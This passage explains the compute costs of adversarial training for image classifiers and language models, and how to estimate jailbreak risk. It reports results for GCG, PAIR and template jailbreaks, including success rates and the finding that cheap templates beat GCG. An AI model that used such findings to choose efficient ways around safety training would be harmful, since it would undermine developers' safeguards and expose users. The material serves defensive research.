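which is the expected probability that the next attack is new after n − 1 attacks. The estimate is therefore out of date by just one attack, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) confirms that its bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Chance matters more, since a few more or fewer rare strategies in the sample could easily move the estimate by a percentage point.

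With a 3% chance per attack, the chance of at least one new strategy in the next 100 successful attacks is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

The answer also depends on what counts as one strategy. All nine attackers in the Go loop used the cyclic attack. If that is a single strategy, no strategy appears exactly once and the estimate is zero, yet the next cyclic attacker won 81% of its games at 512 visits. The estimate would also be misleadingly low for an automatic attacker that has narrowed to a few tricks, as PISmith's seems to have done.

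Most importantly, the formula assumes that every attack is drawn independently from the same unchanging mix of strategies. Software testers use it to estimate the risk of undiscovered bugs, and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits that assurance to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. An adaptive attacker breaks the assumption by choosing each attack based on earlier ones, dropping strategies that fail and spending more effort where new ones seem likely. The 2012 paper describes a search program that adapts in this way, using Good and Turing's estimate to decide where to look next.

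Retraining changes the mixture too. Suppose the developer in the example trains a model to block every strategy in the record. Attackers who carried on as before would succeed only about 3% as often, but every success would use a new strategy. Attackers who noticed the change would stop trying the blocked strategies and concentrate on the rest. After each update, the developer has to start a new record with attacks on the updated system, and the new estimate will again hold only for attackers who keep behaving like those in the record.

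## What these defences cost in compute

Adversarial training uses much more compute than ordinary training because the developer has to generate attacks as well as train the model on them. For image classifiers, the amount of compute depends largely on the number of attack steps. For language models, it depends mostly on how the developer searches for attacks. Some defences also use extra compute on every query.

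### Counting the passes

An ordinary training step runs a batch of pictures forward through the network to compute the loss, then runs a backward pass to compute the gradient with respect to the weights. Each step of a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack also needs a forward and a backward pass, but it computes the gradient with respect to the picture. An attack of K steps followed by one weight update therefore takes about as much compute as K + 1 ordinary training steps, as Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training for Free!* With ten attack steps, training takes about 11 times as much compute.

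Suppose an ordinary training run takes 100 GPU-hours, such as one graphics processor running for 100 hours. The table shows how many GPU-hours training takes with ten-step attacks of one type, and then of two types, such as L∞ and L2 changes.

| Training | Ordinary steps per update | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 100 |
| One attack | 10 + 1 = 11 | 1,100 |
| Two attacks, learning from the more damaging result | 20 + 1 = 21 | 2,100 |
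| Two attacks, learning from both results | 20 + 2 = 22 | 2,200 |
| Two attacks, one chosen at random for each batch | 10 + 1 = 11 | 1,100 |

The random choice adds a second type of attack without using more compute, but it may give weaker protection, as it did for Dai and colleagues.

The K + 1 rule can overstate the computation needed. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) counts an ordinary training step as three forward passes, because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An attack step takes only about two, because it doesn't need the gradients for the weights. Ten attack steps and an update therefore take as much computation as (10 × 2 + 3) / 3 ≈ 7.7 ordinary steps. With the TRADES loss, which also compares the outputs for the clean and altered pictures, the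 figure is 9. In Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 timings, seven-step training took 5,418 minutes and ordinary training took 780, a ratio of 6.9. For seven steps, the finer count gives 5.7 and the K + 1 rule gives 8.

### "Free" training

Shafahi and colleagues noticed that a single backward pass can give the gradients for both the weights and the picture. Their "free" adversarial training uses both:

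1. Run a batch of altered pictures forward and backward once.
2. Use the gradient for the weights to update the network.
3. Use the gradient for the pictures to move the alteration one step in the direction that raises the loss, and cut back any change beyond the limit.
4. Repeat these steps on the same batch, m times in all, then use the final alteration as the starting point for the next batch.

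The repetition lets the attack build up over several steps, although the network changes slightly between them. To keep the total compute the same, the developer divides the number of epochs (passes through the training data) by m. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8 brightness levels.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
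| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

With eight repetitions, the method matched seven-step PGD training in about a seventh of the time. It also made adversarial training on ImageNet possible in two days with four GPUs, where earlier groups had used 53 or 128 GPUs. Awad and colleagues still used it in 2025 for their 36 adversarially trained networks.

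### Training on a single step

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) returned to training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which had produced networks that failed completely against PGD. The main change was to start each attack from a random point within the limit instead of from the clean picture. Each attack step and weight update together take as much compute as two ordinary training steps.

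On CIFAR-10, with the usual limit of 8 levels, the starting point and the size of the step made the difference between moderate robustness and none:

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean start, step of 8 levels | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random start, step of 8 levels | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random start, step of 10 levels | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random start, step of 16 levels | 86.1% | 0.0% |

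Wong and colleagues also checked that weak test attacks hadn't inflated the measured robustness. For small networks that classify handwritten digits, they could calculate robust accuracy exactly. The network trained on single-step attacks classified 96.8% of digits correctly under every possible change of up to 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the one trained on PGD classified 96.7% correctly.

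The main result was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 45% robust accuracy after 6 minutes of training on one GPU. Most of the speedup came from lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which reduces the number of epochs. Both techniques speed up any training. With them, seven-step PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes. The original code by Mądry and colleagues, which trained a different network, took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. Replacing the seven steps with one then made training only about 2.8 times faster.

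An epoch took 13.1 seconds with free training, 25.4 seconds with single-step training and 104.9 seconds with seven-step PGD. Free training takes about as long per epoch as ordinary training, so these times, in a ratio of roughly 1 to 2 to 8, closely fit the K + 1 rule.

Wong and colleagues describe single-step training as just as effective as PGD training. But when they ran both methods for longer, PGD training reached 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, while single-step training reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. A developer who needs many trial runs may still prefer the faster method and use PGD for the final run.

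### Catastrophic overfitting

The two rows with 0.0% accuracy show a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. A network trained on single-step attacks is reasonably robust to PGD for a while, then loses all of that robustness within a couple of epochs. It still does well against FGSM, so the failure doesn't show up in the training loss. Unlike the robust overfitting described earlier, which is a slower decline that appears on new pictures, catastrophic overfitting makes accuracy under PGD collapse even on the training pictures.

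A lack of variety in the attacks may be one cause. FGSM from a clean start changes almost every pixel by exactly the limit, up or down, so the network never trains on smaller changes. It can learn to resist changes of 8 levels without resisting changes of 5. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD against a collapsed network, the successful attacks tended to use these smaller changes. A random start produces them during training, but too long a step pushes nearly every pixel back to the limit.

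To detect a collapse, the developer runs a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training pictures at the end of each epoch. If accuracy on that batch suddenly drops towards zero, the developer stops training and goes back to the last copy saved before the collapse. The 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 make about 391 batches of 128, so an epoch of single-step adversarial training takes about as much compute as 782 ordinary training steps. The check adds about five steps, or less than 1%.

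Stopping early saves only part of the robustness. The run with a clean start kept 38.9% accuracy under PGD, and the one with the 16-level step kept 40.4%, but both were only about 71% accurate on clean pictures. Avoiding the collapse is better, and researchers are still working on how. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, includes plain FGSM training among its baselines to show whether other methods overcome the problem.

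### What more compute buys for image classifiers

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, using more than 10,000 GPU-hours. They varied the size of the network, the loss, the number of attack steps and the amount of synthetic training data. They then sorted the runs into 19 groups by compute, took the most robust network in each group, and fitted the relation

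robust accuracy = C × (compute)^0.01

where C is a constant. With an exponent of 0.01, doubling the compute multiplies accuracy by 2^0.01 ≈ 1.007, which would raise 60% to 60.4%. A hundredfold increase would raise it to 62.8%. The electricity used nearly doubled with each doubling of compute.

The exponent is too imprecise for long-range forecasts. The formula implies that going from 60% to 66% accuracy takes about 14,000 times as much compute. But an exponent reported as 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015 before rounding, so the true multiple could be anywhere from about 600 to nearly 200 million. The runs covered only a hundredfold range of compute. The formula also has no ceiling, so it would eventually predict more than 100% accuracy.

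Bartoldson and colleagues used a formula that does have a ceiling. If the synthetic training pictures were perfect, it would be

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training pictures. The loss combines errors on clean and attacked pictures. More parameters and more pictures shrink the first two terms, but the 0.48 is constant. A second fit converts loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack: accuracy ≈ 1.26 − 0.75 × loss. The table applies both formulas. Compute is proportional to N × D, so increasing both tenfold takes a hundred times as much compute.

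| Parameters and pictures | Relative compute | Predicted loss | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million of each | 1 | 0.65 | 77% |
| 3 billion of each | 100 | 0.58 | 82% |
| 30 billion of each | 10,000 | 0.54 | 85% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.48 | 90% |

Generators do not produce perfect synthetic pictures. For pictures as good as those from the best generator Bartoldson and colleagues had, the same model predicts about 73% for the smallest case in the table and a ceiling of about 84%. Better generators may therefore help more than larger networks.

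According to the formula, the previous best network was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used about the same compute to train a network less than a third the size on more pictures, and gained about one percentage point. With more compute, over 10²¹ operations, they reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, and 93.68% on clean pictures. The AutoAttack result was a record on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, where the previous best was 71.07%. Later in 2024, Sajjad Amini and colleagues raised the record to 75.28% by suppressing small variations in the activations of an already trained network.

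Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. That is up to a billion times the compute used in their largest run, so the estimate assumes that the trend continues far beyond any measurement. Their conclusion that progress needs better methods doesn't depend on the exact number.

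### Pictures that also fool people

Humans may not do much better on altered pictures than the 90% accuracy that the formula predicts for unlimited compute. AutoAttack fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures, and three members of the research team tried to classify those altered pictures. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on all the altered pictures would be 90.46%.

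Some of the alterations had changed what the picture appeared to show, such as one that made a horse look like a dog. Using the answers of the three researchers and the language model GPT-4, Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the altered pictures no longer fitted their labels. Leaving these out raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. On such small pictures, an L∞ limit of 8 levels evidently permits changes that alter the correct label, although it is meant to exclude them. Attacks used in training can also alter the correct label, and some of the compute then teaches the network wrong labels.

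Three researchers are a small and unrepresentative sample. The attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling could be partly a coincidence, because the ceiling depends on the quality of the synthetic pictures and on the form of the equation.

### Searching text and perturbing embeddings

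The K + 1 rule doesn't work for searches over text, because the gradient can help narrow down which tokens to replace but can't reliably identify the best replacement. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) therefore tests many candidates at every step, and each candidate requires a forward pass.

R2D2, the defence that trains a model on GCG strings, runs five search steps each time it updates a string and tests 512 candidates per step. Each step also needs one forward and one backward pass to compute the gradient, so an update takes 5 × 513 = 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes. In 2024, Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search by perturbing the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts its input tokens. Ten PGD steps on the embeddings take 10 forward and 10 backward passes. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, the totals are 2,575 and 30,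 so the text search takes about 86 times as much compute. The difference over a whole training run may be smaller, because R2D2 keeps a pool of strings and doesn't update all of them each time.

The method that uses less compute trains on altered embeddings, most of which match no real token, so no user could type them. Xhonneux and colleagues still found that it protected models against attacks written in text, as latent adversarial training does. Refusal-feature training uses even less compute because it needs no attack steps.

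### The cost of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, running the agent uses the most compute, because each injection the attacker writes has to be tested in a separate run. PIPETTE's attacker trained on twelve tasks per step for 250 steps. If it wrote 16 injections per task, for example, that would take 48,000 runs.

A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. If a trial takes 10,000 tokens and the agent has 4 billion parameters, the trials would need

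48,000 × 10,000 × 2 × 4 billion ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

This figure leaves out the attacker's writing and all weight updates, but it is less than half a percent of the compute used for the record CIFAR-10 classifier. Red-teaming a small agent can therefore take much less compute than training a highly robust classifier of small images. Adversarial training of the image classifier affects every step of a long run, while the agent's developer starts from a model that is already trained.

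Larger models and stronger attackers require more compute, and GPT-Red required far more. A developer can spread this compute across several models by training them all on one attacker's output, but the attacks are then less well adapted to each new model.

### Paying once or paying per query

Adversarial training uses extra compute once per version of a model, while a detector uses it on every query. Suppose a service uses one GPU-second per query, and adversarial training requires an additional 1,000 GPU-hours, or 3.6 million GPU-seconds. A detector that adds 23.7% to the compute for each query, as Anthropic's first classifiers did, would use that much after about 15 million queries. A detector that adds 1% would use that much after 360 million.

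Developers can also use more compute in training to save compute later. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that if a network is half the size that minimises training compute, it needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss. Each query then takes roughly half as much compute.

Extra reasoning is a defence that adds compute only when the model answers queries. In 2025, Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI gave models more compute to reason before answering. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes one of their tests, in which the model has to ignore everything between two markers, where the attacker can write anything. With more reasoning, the success rates of several text attacks fell towards zero. But for pictures altered to fool a different model, the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning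 shown.

McDonald and colleagues think reasoning helps only when the model can still make enough sense of the attacked input to follow its instructions. They tested this on three models that read pictures and had received different amounts of adversarial training. Each picture contained a planted sentence, which they tried to make the model repeat using a PGD attack with a limit of 16 levels. In half the tests, the prompt told the model to ignore any text in the picture. The table shows the attacker's loss after 300 steps, averaged over two runs. A higher loss means the model is less likely to write the planted sentence.

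| Adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Moderate | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the model with extensive adversarial training. In another test, a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters gained little robustness from longer reasoning until the researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images. So, at least for attacks on images, reasoning seems able to add to adversarial training but not to replace it.

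Reasoning can also use a lot of compute. If a service normally writes answers of 200 tokens and adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning, it generates 11 times as many tokens. Ten-step adversarial training multiplies training compute by the same factor, but reasoning adds compute to every query, including harmless ones. The increase is smaller if the model would have reasoned at length anyway.

### Measuring risk by the attacker's compute

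*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) plots the share of harmful requests on which an attack has succeeded against the average compute it has used. Two measures summarise this curve. The first is the compute at which the attack has succeeded on half of the requests. The second is average efficiency, the area under the curve divided by the total compute, which can be calculated even for attacks that never reach half.

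The tests covered three kinds of jailbreak, with up to ten attempts each: random ready-made templates, PAIR's rewritten requests and GCG's strings of tokens. GCG tries 128 candidate strings per attempt, so one attempt takes at least 128 forward passes through the target model. The table gives the compute, in trillions of operations, needed to succeed on half of the requests.

| Target model | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
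|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | Not reached |
| Qwen3-4B with added safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

GCG needed 20 times as much compute against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest one, while templates needed only 2.8 times as much. An attacker would choose templates, which still succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger model within ten attempts. Much of the increase for GCG came from model size. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each pass takes about 14 times as much computation, and the attack needed only about 1.4 times as many passes.

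After safety training by reinforcement learning on harmful requests in ordinary language, attacking Qwen3-4B with templates and PAIR took somewhat more compute, but GCG's success rate after ten steps rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this rise to the mismatch between the natural language used in training and the odd strings that GCG finds. Template attacks on the safety-trained model needed the least compute for cybercrime and the most for harassment, which took about five times as much.

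Later training can undo earlier protection. In the Tulu 3 family, attack templates succeeded on 50% of requests after supervised fine-tuning, 67% after preference optimisation and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The compute needed to succeed on half of the requests fell from 52.4 to 25.7 trillion operations. A developer who measures the compute an attack needs only once may miss such a decline.

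The absolute figures need checking. The formula for an attempt includes a pass by the model that judges the answer. That model has 8 billion parameters and processes at least about 1,800 tokens, so one pass should take about 29 trillion operations, which is more than several of the totals in the table. If the judge's share differs between attacks, the ratios are affected too.

All the figures are also upper limits on what an attacker needs, because the tests included no adaptive attacks. Ten GCG steps are very few, so "not reached" means only that the attack would need more steps. The attacker could use less compute by finding strings on another model, though these worked on only 15% of requests to the new target. Compute is also only part of what an attack takes, since a person who tries jailbreaks by hand uses hardly any but may work for days and lose several accounts.

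Even GCG, the most compute-intensive of these attacks, needs very little compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that it took 3 to 10 GPU-hours for 200 requests, or between one and three minutes of one GPU per request. A defence would have to raise the attacker's compute many hundredfold before the cost of hardware alone deterred anyone. Howe and colleagues also found, at every model size they tested, that attackers can keep the same success rate while increasing their compute more slowly than defenders.
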